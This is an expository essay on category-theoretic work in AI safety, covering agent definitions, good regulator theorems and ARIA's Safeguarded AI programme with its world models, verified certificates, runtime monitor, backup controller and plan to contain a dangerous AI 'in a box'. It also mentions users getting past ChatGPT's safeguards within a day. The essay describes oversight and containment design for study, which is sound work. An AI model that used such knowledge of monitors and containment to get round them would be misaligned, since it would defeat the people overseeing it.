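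Shah also showed that the definition rules out very little. He gave a frame in which the "agent" is the atmosphere, which can trap sunlight or not, while the ice sheets melt or don't. The atmosphere can "ensure" that the world is neutral or warmer. He deliberately picked an unnatural example, but it satisfies every condition. Similarly, if we swap the rows and columns of the umbrella table, which always gives another valid frame, the weather becomes the agent and can also ensure "dry" by choosing sun.

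Garrabrant takes free choice as given and studies what follows from it, so a frame suits only things we have already decided to treat as choosing, and was never a test for agency. Shah thought frames were worth having because people in AI safety had argued for years about where to draw the line around an agent without a good way to compare the lines. He also told readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. That seems right, because one needs the sets $A$ and $E$ to define a frame, and identifying them is the hard part for a trained network. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) brings frames closer to current AI by using them in a mathematical model of goal-seeking processes that run inside a simulation.

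### When a controller has beliefs

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They proved much less than the title states, and Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called theirs perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. The title's claim interests alignment researchers because, if anything that reliably achieves a goal must contain a model of its surroundings, there is something definite to look for inside a capable AI.

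Control theorists have a related but more careful result, the internal model principle. Alfred Harwood explained it to alignment researchers in *The Internal Model Principle*, hoping it would help with the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* takes up the same question. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) restated the principle in categorical terms and asked when a controller the principle describes can be interpreted as holding beliefs. Japan's science and technology agency JST funded one of the paper's four researchers, ARIA funded another, and the John Templeton Foundation funded the other two.

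A dock gate is a small example. The tide has four phases a day: first high, first low, second high and second low. If the gate is open at high tide, the dock floods, then drains by the next phase. The gate's controller has two states, "shut" and "open". It switches state at every phase unless the dock is flooded, when it keeps its current state for one phase. The dock meets all four of the theorem's assumptions.

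1. There is an environment (the tide), a plant (the dock) and a controller. Nothing the other two do affects the environment.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches a set of target states and stays there. The dock stops flooding within four phases.
3. Once the system has settled, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The gate simply alternates.
4. Once the system has settled, the state of the environment fixes the state of everything else. At high water the gate is shut and the dock is dry.

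Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a simplification that keeps step with the original. For systems without inputs, it is a map $\mu$ from the states of a system $X$ onto the states of a simpler system $M$ such that

$$\mu(\text{next}_X(x)) = \text{next}_M(\mu(x)).$$

Letting the system move and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then letting the model move. The paper proves that under the first three assumptions, the settled controller is a model of the whole settled system, including the controller. Adding the fourth assumption makes it a model of the environment alone as well. In the dock example, $\mu$ sends both high tides to "shut" and both low tides to "open".

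To get beliefs, they turn the map around. When the controller is in state $m$, they read it as believing that the world is in one of the states

$$\mu^{-1}(m) = \{x : \mu(x) = m\}.$$

A shut gate is interpreted as the belief that it is the first or second high tide. One phase later the gate is open, and the belief has changed to the first or second low tide, which is the correct update given how tides work. The main theorem is that every model of this kind gives beliefs that change consistently with Bayesian filtering, the standard method for tracking a hidden state that changes over time.

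The proof uses Markov categories, which treat random processes as boxes in a diagram and state Bayes' rule as an equation between diagrams. That equation applies to both possibilities and numerical probabilities. The theorem concerns possibilities, so the beliefs it attributes to the gate don't include which high tide is likelier. Those beliefs also never respond to evidence, because a settled controller takes no input. The assumptions exclude many ordinary devices. For example, a controller that must keep correcting for noise to stay within a tolerance violates the third assumption. The researchers found the fourth hard to justify.

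Five months later the same four people removed most of these restrictions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, start with an agent, an environment and a set $G$ of joint states that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ that the pair never leaves once it is in it. When the agent is in state $x$, its attributed belief is

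$$\psi(x) = \{y : (x, y) \in R\},$$

the set of environment states compatible with $x$. If the pair never leaves $R$, then whatever the environment does next must be compatible with the agent's next state, and that is just what it takes for the belief to update correctly. The theorem runs in both directions. An agent is a good regulator exactly when one can read it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met. This time observations can matter, and the agent needn't see the whole environment.

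But if someone welds the dock gate shut, the dock never floods, so the gate is a good regulator and by either theorem has a model. That model has one state and one unchanging belief, that the tide is in one of its four phases. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* makes this kind of objection to the older control-theory version, using a bicycle's suspension. The spring's length tracks the height of the ground closely enough to meet the formal criteria, though nobody would say that the spring has an internal model of the road. Thobani wants a model to make predictions that the agent can use to guide its actions.

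Virgo and colleagues accept cases like the welded gate, and their own example is a doorstop. They contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs narrow as clues come in, and explain the difference by how intertwined the agent's state is with its surroundings. They also hold that beliefs and goals belong partly to the observer, who chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which set $R$ to use. Earlier work on the same idea gives their position some support. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) found that every machine has a trivial interpretation but that a large class of machines has no other kind, so an interesting interpretation does reveal something about the machine. But there is no measure of "intertwined" yet, so anyone applying the theorem can tell detectives from doorstops only by eye.

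Neither of the 2025 papers analyses a trained AI system. Virgo and colleagues present theirs as possible groundwork for machine-learning research on extracting world models from trained agents. Applying it directly to a large network would require finding a suitable set $R$ among an enormous number of joint states, then showing that the resulting beliefs are closer to the detective's than to the doorstop's.

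### Structured active inference

Smithe approached agents as something to build. His categorical definition in *Polynomial Life* (2022) used a construction called statistical games. *Structured Active Inference* (2024), written with funding from VERSES, generalises active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts its observations and acts to reduce the gap between its predictions and what it observes. The usual mathematics gives an agent a fixed list of actions and observations. Smithe pointed out that it therefore has no standard way to describe a change in the available actions, such as when someone gets on a bicycle.

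In his definition an agent has two parts. The generative model is the agent's simulation of the world, with a set $S$ of hidden states, a rule for how actions change them and a rule for what the agent would observe. The controller chooses the actions. Its own state is a probability distribution over $S$, which represents what the agent currently believes. Writing $\mathcal{D}S$ for the set of such distributions, $O$ for the observations and $A$ for the actions, the controller for an ordinary fixed interface consists of two functions:

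$$\text{policy}: \mathcal{D}S \times O \to A, \qquad \text{inference}: \mathcal{D}S \times O \to \mathcal{D}S.$$

The controller's interface is the dual of the model's, so each one's outputs are the other's inputs. Together they form a closed system that the agent can run forward to see where a plan would lead. Smithe replaces the fixed pair $(O, A)$ with a polynomial functor so that the available actions can vary with the situation.

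This makes policies typed. For example, a program that works with a file has two situations, "closed" and "open", and three actions: opening leads from closed to open, reading from open to open, and closing from open to closed. The actions are the arrows of a category, and a policy is a chain of arrows that compose. "Open, read, close" is a valid policy, but a type-checker can reject "read" from a closed file before the agent does anything. Smithe calls this a step towards formal verification and safer artificial agents.

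Smithe had larger ambitions for the framework. Agents could manage other agents by passing formal statements of a goal to the ones that carry it out, and could revise their own structure by treating changes of structure as actions. Designers could write goals and constraints as logical predicates and judge whether an agent satisfies them in a given context. An agent might be allowed to pursue a goal only after someone had certified it as safe. Smithe cited Dalrymple's plans for ARIA on this point, and expected such logic to be crucial for verifiably safe AI.

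The paper proves little of this. Smithe checks that the definition reduces to the usual active inference agent when the interface is fixed, and sketches how hierarchical agents fit in. He described the paper as an announcement of work in progress, with a full version to follow. It contains no verified policy or trained system.

Type-checking is also a weak form of safety. "Open, overwrite, close" is as well typed as "open, read, close", even if the file holds the only copy of someone's medical records. Somebody has to write a predicate that forbids the overwrite. The check would then run against the agent's generative model, which, as Smithe notes, may be quite different from the process that produces the agent's observations.

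This definition is a more permissive test for agency than the one based on beliefs. It specifies what kind of function "inference" is but includes no equation requiring it to follow Bayes' rule, so a controller that ignores its observations and never updates its beliefs has the right form. Even a doorstop qualifies if it is modelled with one hidden state and one action. A designer knows what went into the agent and can add whatever conditions are useful, and the consistency equation of Virgo and colleagues would be a natural choice. The permissiveness matters more to anyone who starts with a trained language model, because training produces a single network without labelling one part "generative model" and another "controller".

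### Natural latents and infra-Bayesianism

Two other theories from agent foundations are natural candidates for categorical treatment. One developed from Wentworth's account of abstraction at the 2021 summit. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about their observations but explain them with different hidden, or latent, variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the other's. For alignment, the question is whether a human concept has a counterpart in an AI's model of the world.

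Suppose both agents see two long batches of flips of the same bent coin. One agent explains the flips by the coin's bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, and either batch alone is enough to work out the bias almost exactly. These are the two conditions for a natural latent. If the other agent's variable also makes the batches independent, it must carry all the information they share. That includes the bias, since each batch reveals it. So one can calculate the bias, at least approximately, from the other agent's variable, whatever form that variable takes.

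None of this needs category theory, but the arguments rely on conditional independence between variables, which string diagrams in a Markov category can express. At least one attempt to rebuild the theory this way has begun, though it had not reached the main theorem when its author last described it. A proof that used only the rules of Markov categories would hold for probabilities and also for descriptions that state only which outcomes are possible. It would therefore cover the beliefs that Baltieri and colleagues attribute to controllers.

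The other theory, Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, is for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. The agent uses sets of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case. These sets don't fit easily into string diagrams, where two boxes with no wire between them can slide past each other without changing the result. Suppose one box flips a fair coin, the other is an opponent who picks heads or tails by an unknown rule, and the agent bets that the two will differ. If the opponent picks first, the agent wins half the time. If the coin lands first and the opponent can see it, in the worst case the opponent copies it and the agent never wins. The order matters even though the diagram shows no connection, so a categorical version has to keep track of what the opponent could have seen.

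## What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme asked category theory to do

In his plan for Safeguarded AI, David Dalrymple wanted mathematicians to develop a language precise enough to describe the surroundings in which a powerful AI system acts and to state which outcomes are acceptable there. He left open how the system works inside. His plan therefore didn't need a clean way to distinguish agents from inert objects, which researchers who used category theory to define agents had never found.

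ARIA gave him the freedom to try this. Parliament created the agency to fund research that might lead to technological breakthroughs, and the UK's science department sponsors it (ARIA, 2025). Under ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), expert reviewers advise the programme director, who picks a portfolio of projects to serve the programme's goals. One person's enthusiasm for category theory could therefore shape a large public programme.

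### From a forum post to a public programme

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. He published an early draft of his plan as a forum post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, on 20 December 2022, according to LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture*. The name comes from *The Open Agency Model* by Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford who wanted people and AI systems to share important tasks instead of handing them to a single opaque agent.

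Dalrymple's version separated learning about the world, planning and acting. Some AI systems would help people write a model of how the world works and specify what they want to avoid. Others would search for a plan that does well in that model, and people would review the plan before anyone used it.

This depended on several bets. One was that people could still understand a model of the world accurate enough to plan against. Another was that a list of outcomes to avoid could keep people safe without a full theory of human values. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives his example of someone who knows nothing about music but can still protect their ears by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Dalrymple also bet that AI could help prove that a trained system avoids the listed outcomes.

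He thought building the world model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie pointed out that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while others carried out the plan.

At ARIA, Dalrymple started with a smaller goal. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks. The AI system would have to beat existing methods on performance and robustness, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

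The demonstration was also meant to make rivals more willing to choose AI with safety guarantees. Dalrymple modelled two rivals who each choose between that and unrestricted AI. If they expect the safer route to take 30 years and to yield 3% of the economic value in the meantime, neither wants it even if the other agrees. If they expect 13 years and 6%, each does best by choosing it as long as the other does too. So the programme could change the rivals' choices by changing what they expected. The exact thresholds are unreliable because they depend on rough guesses, such as the chance that unrestricted AI causes a catastrophe.

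The same year, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) grouped the plan with similar proposals from other researchers. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All the proposals combine a world model, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that provides evidence that the AI system meets the specification in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing alone can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

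### The workflow on a power grid

At every moment, a grid's generators must supply as much power as its customers use. Human experts still do most of the balancing, as Matteo Capucci, a category theorist with ARIA funding, noted in a comment on Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025). Suppose a grid company wants an AI controller to take over this work.

Engineers and AI assistants first write the world model together. It covers the power stations, lines, batteries, weather and customer demand, as well as what the controller can measure and switch. The assistants might extract figures from spreadsheets or equations from scientific papers. Human experts audit the model because every later step relies on it.

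Next they write a specification in the vocabulary of the model. Dalrymple's example is a limit on harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing:

$$P(\text{harm if the AI acts, and no harm if it does nothing}) \le p.$$

Both halves refer to the same weather, demand and equipment faults. For example, a hospital on this grid might have 1,000 equally likely futures. It loses power in ten of them if the AI does nothing and in four if the AI acts, and three of those four are among the original ten. The AI cuts the risk of an outage from 1% to 0.4%, but in one future it causes an outage that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the probability in the formula is 0.1%. If the limit were 0.05%, this controller would fail even though it prevents outages in seven futures.

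The formula therefore limits the harm an AI system causes but does not count the harm it prevents, which would need a separate requirement. Somebody also has to decide what "doing nothing" means on a grid that always needs balancing. Leaving the present human operators in charge seems a sensible baseline, but another choice would change the probability. Dalrymple wanted the people affected to deliberate over such choices, including the value of $p$, and planned to fund social scientists to work out how they could do so.

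An AI system then looks for a controller and a certificate that it meets the specification. This works like a crossword, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. For a small example, take a battery that keeps the grid going when supply falls short. Each minute it gains one unit of charge with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3, and it is so large that it never fills up. Someone wants a limit on the chance that it ever runs empty. The AI offers the function $V(k) = 2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of units in the battery. The checker only has to confirm that

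$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,V(k+1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,V(k-1) = V(k).$$

So whatever the charge is now, the average value of $V$ one minute later equals its current value. $V$ is never negative, and it equals 1 when the battery is empty. If the chance of running empty were greater than $V(k)$, those cases alone would raise the average above $V(k)$, which the equation rules out. A battery that starts with ten units therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever running empty. Mathematicians call a function like this a supermartingale if its average never rises.

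The gatekeeper checks the certificate and lets the company use the controller only if the certificate is valid. People have to trust the checker but not the AI system that did the searching, so Dalrymple wanted the checker to be simple enough for people to verify formally. A failed check could produce a counterexample for the AI to train on before trying again. He wasn't certain that AI could find full proofs for realistic systems, so as a fallback he allowed statistical evidence from randomised algorithms whose estimates provably approach the right answer as they run for longer.

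Once the controller is running, a monitor compares readings from the grid with the world model to look for signs that the model no longer fits. The system also keeps a backup controller, which performs less well but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations. For example, the backup might keep extra power stations running at all times, which is safe but expensive. If the safety check on the main controller fails, the backup takes over.

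In an interview that Baez transcribed, Dalrymple said he intended the workflow for what he called "the critical period in the middle". AI systems would then be too dangerous to connect to the internet or even talk to, but people could still contain them if they tried. The contained system would design special-purpose controllers like the one for the grid. Baez compared this arrangement to a genie in a box, with Dalrymple designing the box and leaving the genie to others.

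### Why one modelling language was not enough

Even this one example mixes several kinds of mathematics. Differential equations describe how fast the generators spin. A circuit breaker is either open or closed. Wind power varies at random, and the controller may be a neural network with millions of parameters. Engineers have good languages for each of these, but the specification concerns all of them at once. Other fields matter too. Dalrymple pointed out that a lockdown during an epidemic changes when people use electricity.

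Dalrymple asked the theorists for a "meta-ontology". An ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and how they are related, such as generators, lines and the currents between them. A meta-ontology is a general framework in which people can write many such lists. Differential equations are one, since they can describe generators but aren't specific to them. He rejected the alternative of a single large language containing everything a modeller might need, because early AI researchers had tried to write the contents of the world into their programs by hand, and the world turned out to be too complicated. Kolly and Segerie thought in 2023 that building a good enough meta-ontology out of category theory was the plan's main bottleneck.

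This became the job of the programme's theory strand, which ARIA funded first because most of the plan depended on its progress. The theorists had to define languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates, and to give every expression in them an exact meaning. ARIA prioritised short descriptions over ones that a computer could process quickly. That is reasonable for a model that people must audit, but it left the software developers with a hard problem.

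The languages had to handle both discrete states, like the breaker's, and continuous ones, like a generator's speed. Dalrymple also wanted to allow state spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which one needs to describe, for example, the temperature at every point along a cable. He asked only that the space of states be σ-compact, meaning it can be built from a sequence of compact pieces. Roughly, a piece is compact if finitely many sample points can cover it to any chosen accuracy. The number line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on eventually reach every point.

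They also had to cover several kinds of dynamics. In deterministic dynamics, the present state fixes the next one. In stochastic dynamics, it fixes a probability for each possible next state. In nondeterministic dynamics, it fixes only which next states are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested nondeterministic dynamics for human behaviour, which they doubted anyone could model both accurately and understandably. The modeller lists what people might do, and the verifier checks that the system is safe whichever of these they do.

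Stochastic and nondeterministic models correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is the kind that one can express as probabilities, as with the battery's 1/3 chance of losing a unit. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind for which one has no good basis for choosing a probability. The engineers may know only that the battery's chance of losing a unit is somewhere between 1/4 and 1/3, and that it may change from minute to minute. A world model can represent both kinds with a credal set, which is a set $C$ of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. The specification then has to hold for all of them:

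$$P(\text{harm}) \le p \quad \text{for every } P \in C.$$

The battery's certificate passes this stricter test. If the chance of losing a unit is $q$, the average value of $V$ after one minute is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{2}q\right) V(k),$$

which is never more than $V(k)$ as long as $q$ is at most 1/3. The 1 in 1,024 limit therefore holds throughout the range. But if $q$ could be as high as 0.4, this certificate would fail. The AI could offer $(2/3)^k$ instead, which gives a limit of about 1.7%. Admitting a little more ignorance has made the guarantee about eighteen times weaker, so engineers can't simply make the range enormous to be safe.

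Category theory also had its clearest mathematical use in credal sets. Dalrymple noted in his original post that several researchers had independently invented versions of them, with different names and quirks. The sets in Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism are one version. He credited category theory with separating the common idea from the quirks. The tool is a monad, a rule for chaining steps that each return something more complicated than a single value, such as a set of distributions.

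But participants in a December 2023 workshop, held before the programme began, noted that with the available monads, the order of two steps can matter even when neither uses the other's result, as with the coin and the opponent who may or may not see it land. They asked whether naming the uncertain quantities could avoid this problem.

ARIA also asked for three ways to combine models, all of which a model of a power grid would use. The first lets a system switch between modes, as when a region loses its connection to the rest of the grid and has to balance its own supply and demand. The second lets two systems run side by side and agree at their boundary, as two regions must agree on the power flowing between them. The third lets the output of one model set the parameters of another, as a weather forecast does for a model of demand. The open stock and flow diagrams that Baez and colleagues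 built for epidemics already covered a simple case of agreement at a boundary, but only for one type of model.

ARIA also wanted users to be able to prove that a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one, or at least that the error stays within a known limit. It wanted the languages to handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. If an engineer replaced one transformer, the world model and the safety proof should need only a small update, as a large program does when a programmer edits one file.

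### The argument for categorical foundations

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director in 2026 and rewrote the thesis that May. Ammann wanted a meta-ontology for the same reason, writing in *Safeguarded AI* that committing to any one modelling language would limit what people could use the tools for. Ammann's "bet" was that category theory could supply a common foundation. Circuits, Petri nets, string diagrams and the tree structures that represent computer programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, because each consists of objects related according to specific rules, so one foundation could serve them all. Ammann thought this shared structure also makes it possible to reason about a whole from its parts.

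The first half of this is convincing. A common format would let people store, search and update very different models with the same software. Ammann compares it to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which treats data as tables. The relational model became the basis of most business databases, although it contains no knowledge about any particular business.

The second half needs more work. A circuit and a Petri net are both diagrams, but a wire in the circuit carries a voltage, while a Petri net moves whole tokens from place to place. To join them, someone has to specify how voltages correspond to tokens and show that the correspondence preserves whatever property they care about. Category theory gives an exact way to state that requirement, but someone has to prove that it is met for each pair of languages.

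Baez suggested a more practical reason, that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. The 2024 call encouraged categorical approaches such as string diagrams and functorial semantics, in which a functor gives each diagram its meaning. It was also open to other approaches if they fitted with probability and causal reasoning.

### Who received the awards

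ARIA planned to spend up to £3.5 million on the theory strand in its first year and estimated £1.9 million for a second. These would total about £5.4 million, or 9% of the programme's £59 million, so most of the budget was not meant for mathematicians. The planned theory funding is still more than twice the $2.8 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has awarded to Topos since 2020.

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but its *Safeguarded AI* project list has 22 entries, seven of them now marked as closed. If all 22 had shared the first-year maximum equally, each would have received about £159,000.

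| Lead | Institution | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Double categorical systems theory | Active |
| Sam Staton | University of Oxford | Categorical probability | Active |
| Ohad Kammar | University of Edinburgh | Core representation for Safeguarded AI | Closed |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Multimodal Petri nets | Active |
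| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Categorical programming | Closed |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent | Logic for specification languages | Active |
| David Corfield | Independent | Philosophical applied category theory | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi | University of Pisa | Monoidal coalgebraic metrics | Active |
| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | String diagrams for probabilistic processes | Closed |
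| Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | String diagrams for probabilistic logic | Active |
| Nicola Gambino | University of Manchester | Profunctors | Active |
| Alessandro Abate | University of Oxford | Formal certification of AI agents | Active |
| Radu Calinescu | University of York | Stochastic modelling and verification | Active |
| Mirco Giacobbe | University of Birmingham | Supermartingale certificates | Active |
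| Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | Quantitative logic for verified machine learning | Active |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience | Learning-theoretic AI safety | Closed |
| Nobuko Yoshida | University of Oxford | Protocols for distributed processes | Closed |
| Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell | Reasoning about randomised distributed systems | Closed |
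| Alex Kavvos | University of Bristol | Event structures as world models | Active |
| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Tensor methods for verifying neural networks | Closed |
| Fernando Rosas | University of Sussex | Multi-scale abstractions for world models | Active |
| Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard | University of Kent | Types for probabilistic programs | Active |

In *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez (2025) identified nine of these as category theory projects. Two more have categorical tools (profunctors and string diagrams) in their titles, so at least half the teams were using category theory.

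Myers's team at Topos UK set out to build a framework for engineers, other stakeholders and software to design together an auditable model of an AI system's surroundings. Staton's team in Oxford worked on imprecise probability, which gives bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour, as well as on random systems that change over time and version control for models. Kammar's team in Edinburgh designed a language based on quasi-Borel spaces, which extend probability theory to programs that take other programs as inputs. Hadzihasanovic's team in Tallinn developed Petri nets whose places and events can change when the system enters a new mode, as modelling the disconnected region of the grid requires. Master and Mihejevs's team in Glasgow worked on a programming language for writing functors and other categorical constructions directly.

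Two of these teams belonged to new organisations that ARIA funded. Libkind, Myers and Owen Lynch, all at Topos in Berkeley, wrote the proposal that became Myers's project. After ARIA accepted it, they moved to Britain to work at a second branch, Topos UK, with Tim Hosgood, José Siqueira and Xiaoyan Li, who had worked on StockFlow. The other organisation, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (Glaive), is a non-profit company that uses category theory to check AI systems. Besides Master and Mihejevs, its members included Dylan Braithwaite, André Videla, Jules Hedges and Neil Ghani, whom Symbolica had also hired.

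ARIA is a civilian agency, but Leinster, who had publicised Master's call to refuse military money, was suspicious of it. He commented on Baez's post that ARIA seemed to have links to the military and intelligence world, and that he had read it aimed to be a British DARPA. Corfield replied that he had seen nothing troublesome and that the work had mostly been "great fun". The programme was then in its first year and was funding Corfield, so his answer is useful mainly as a description of what the meetings were like.

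Other teams used no category theory. Giacobbe's team in Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, the kind in the battery example, and Calinescu's team in York models and verifies systems with random behaviour. Their methods come from probability theory and computer science, and people can apply them before a unifying language exists.

ARIA wanted the theorists to build on one another's work. They met every quarter, and twice a year they rated how well their colleagues collaborated in a confidential survey. One lead author was to combine the results into a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. According to Baez's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (Azimuth, 2025), Myers had the job of integrating all the teams' formalisms before ARIA narrowed the programme in late 2025. Myers's candidate for the common framework was the double operadic theory of systems.

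## How the double operadic theory joins and compares models

ARIA wanted the theorists' languages to let people join models of different parts of a system and check a coarse model against a detailed one. In March 2024, Capucci and Myers were developing the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). The notes for a small meeting of Topos and Oxford researchers that month, LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions*, describe DOTS as an abstract structure for doing both. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out the framework in detail, in work funded by ARIA.

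DOTS has four main ingredients. A system is whatever the modeller is modelling. Its interface is the part that other systems can affect or observe. An interaction is a pattern for connecting interfaces, such as a wiring diagram. Applying an interaction to systems gives a new system with its own interface. A map compares two systems, for example by sending each state of a detailed model to a state of a simpler one.

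These words have no fixed meaning in the theory. Someone who works with differential equations will define them differently from someone who works with Petri nets, and Libkind and Myers see no reason to make the definitions agree. DOTS specifies only how the ingredients must fit together.

### A room and its heater

A Moore machine is a simple kind of system that moves in steps. It has a set of states $S$, a set of inputs $I$, a set of outputs $O$ and two functions:

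$$r: S \to O, \qquad u: I \times S \to S.$$

The readout $r$ gives the output in each state, and the update $u$ gives the next state from the current input and state. The interface consists of $I$ and $O$, so other machines cannot access $S$.

A room can be modeled as a system whose state and output are both its temperature $T$, in whole degrees, and whose input is the setting of a heater. At each step, $T$ rises by 1 if the heater is on and falls by 1 if it is off. A controller takes a temperature as input and has two states, "on" and "off". It outputs its state. Its next state is "on" if the input temperature is below 20, and "off" otherwise.

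To join them, we first put the two machines side by side. This gives one machine whose state is a pair $(T, c)$, where $c$ is the controller's state, and which still needs an input for each part. An interaction supplies those inputs. For Moore machines, an interaction from an interface $(I, O)$ to an interface $(I', O')$ is a lens, which is a pair of functions

$$f: O \to O', \qquad f^\#: I' \times O \to I.$$

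The function $f$ turns the outputs of the parts into the output of the whole. The function $f^\#$ runs the other way and works out what each part receives, given the input to the whole and the current outputs of the parts. Nothing outside affects this room, so $I'$ has only one element and we can leave it out:

$$f(T, c) = T, \qquad f^\#(T, c) = (c, T).$$

The controller's output goes to the room, the temperature goes to the controller, and an outside observer sees only the temperature. The output of a Moore machine depends only on its current state, so both outputs are available before either machine updates its state, and the feedback creates no circular dependency.

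Starting from 18 degrees with the heater on, the joined machine goes through six states and returns to where it began:

$$(18, \text{on}) \to (19, \text{on}) \to (20, \text{on}) \to (21, \text{off}) \to (20, \text{off}) \to (19, \text{off}) \to (18, \text{on}).$$

The temperature stays between 18 and 21. The cycle comes from connecting the room and the controller, because the controller always reacts to the temperature one step late. With the heater stuck on, the room would warm forever, and a controller that kept receiving the same temperature would settle after one step. From $(18, \text{off})$, the room cools to 17 before it joins the same cycle.

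Joining can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. Libkind and Myers feed the output of one counter into a second. Each counter stores one binary digit and flips it when it receives a 1. They describe the result as a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and starts again, which is true as long as the first counter receives a 1 at every step. If it receives a 0 while its own digit is 1, its digit stays the same, but the second counter still receives a 1 and flips. DOTS doesn't prevent this, but because the lens specifies every connection, it can be found by working through a few steps by hand.

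### Simplifying before and after joining

Now suppose that someone cares only about whether the temperature is even or odd. This is artificial, but it makes the mathematics easy to check. The simple room has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every step. It needs only a constant input, since the temperature changes parity whether the heater is on or off. The simple controller has one state and never does anything.

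A map from one Moore machine to another consists of a function $s$ on states, a function $g$ on outputs and a function $g^\#: I_1 \times O_1 \to I_2$ on inputs. For every state $x$ and input $i$ of the first machine, they must satisfy

$$g(r_1(x)) = r_2(s(x)), \qquad s(u_1(i, x)) = u_2\big(g^\#(i, r_1(x)),\, s(x)\big).$$

The left-hand equation requires the outputs to match. The right-hand equation requires that moving and then simplifying give the same state as simplifying and then moving. Baltieri and colleagues used this condition, without inputs, to define a model.

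For the room, $s$ sends $T$ to its parity. Both $T + 1$ and $T - 1$ have the opposite parity to $T$, so the condition holds. For the controller, it holds automatically because the simple version has only one state.

We can also join the simple machines with a lens that sends the parity to the simple controller and the constant signal to the simple room. The table compares this pair with the original one.

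| Step | Detailed machines, joined | Parity of that temperature | Simple machines, joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18, on | even | even |
| 1 | 19, on | odd | odd |
| 2 | 20, on | even | even |
| 3 | 21, off | odd | odd |
| 4 | 20, off | even | even |
| 5 | 19, off | odd | odd |
| 6 | 18, on | even | even |

Joining and then simplifying gives the third column, and simplifying and then joining gives the fourth. The two columns agree. In DOTS, one can know this without running the joined machines if the map for each part is valid and the two wirings correspond, meaning that each simple part receives the simplified version of what its detailed counterpart receives. This saves almost no work with two machines. But for a thousand parts with ten states each, checking the parts separately involves 10,000 states, while checking the joined system involves $10^{1000}$.

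However, the simple model loses nearly everything of interest. It reduces a six-step cycle to two steps and sets no limit on the temperature. It would also be a valid simplification of a room whose heater was stuck on.

A more useful simplification would call the room "cold" below 20 degrees and "warm" from 20 upwards, but it fails. With the heater on, a room at 18 degrees is still cold one step later, while a room at 19 degrees becomes warm, so no rule that uses only "cold" and "on" can give both results. Most simplifications in engineering are approximate in this way, but the maps of Moore machines in the 2025 paper must satisfy their equations exactly. LocalCharts listed approximate decomposition as an open problem in 2024.

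The same kind of map can describe behaviour. A clock is a machine whose states are the whole numbers and which moves to the next number at each step. A map from the clock to the heated room is a trajectory of the room: it assigns a state to every moment, and each state leads to the next. The six-step cycle is a map from a clock with only six states, and following it with the parity map gives a trajectory of the simple model. Steady states are also maps, as are some of the functions engineers use to prove stability, which helps in giving guarantees for joined systems.

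### Two kinds of arrow

Lenses and maps both relate one interface to another, but they differ in the direction they send inputs. When we join machines with a lens, outputs go from the parts to the whole, and inputs go from the whole to the parts. When we compare machines with a map, inputs and outputs both go from the detailed machine to the simple one. A single kind of arrow can't easily represent both, so DOTS uses a double category, which has two kinds.

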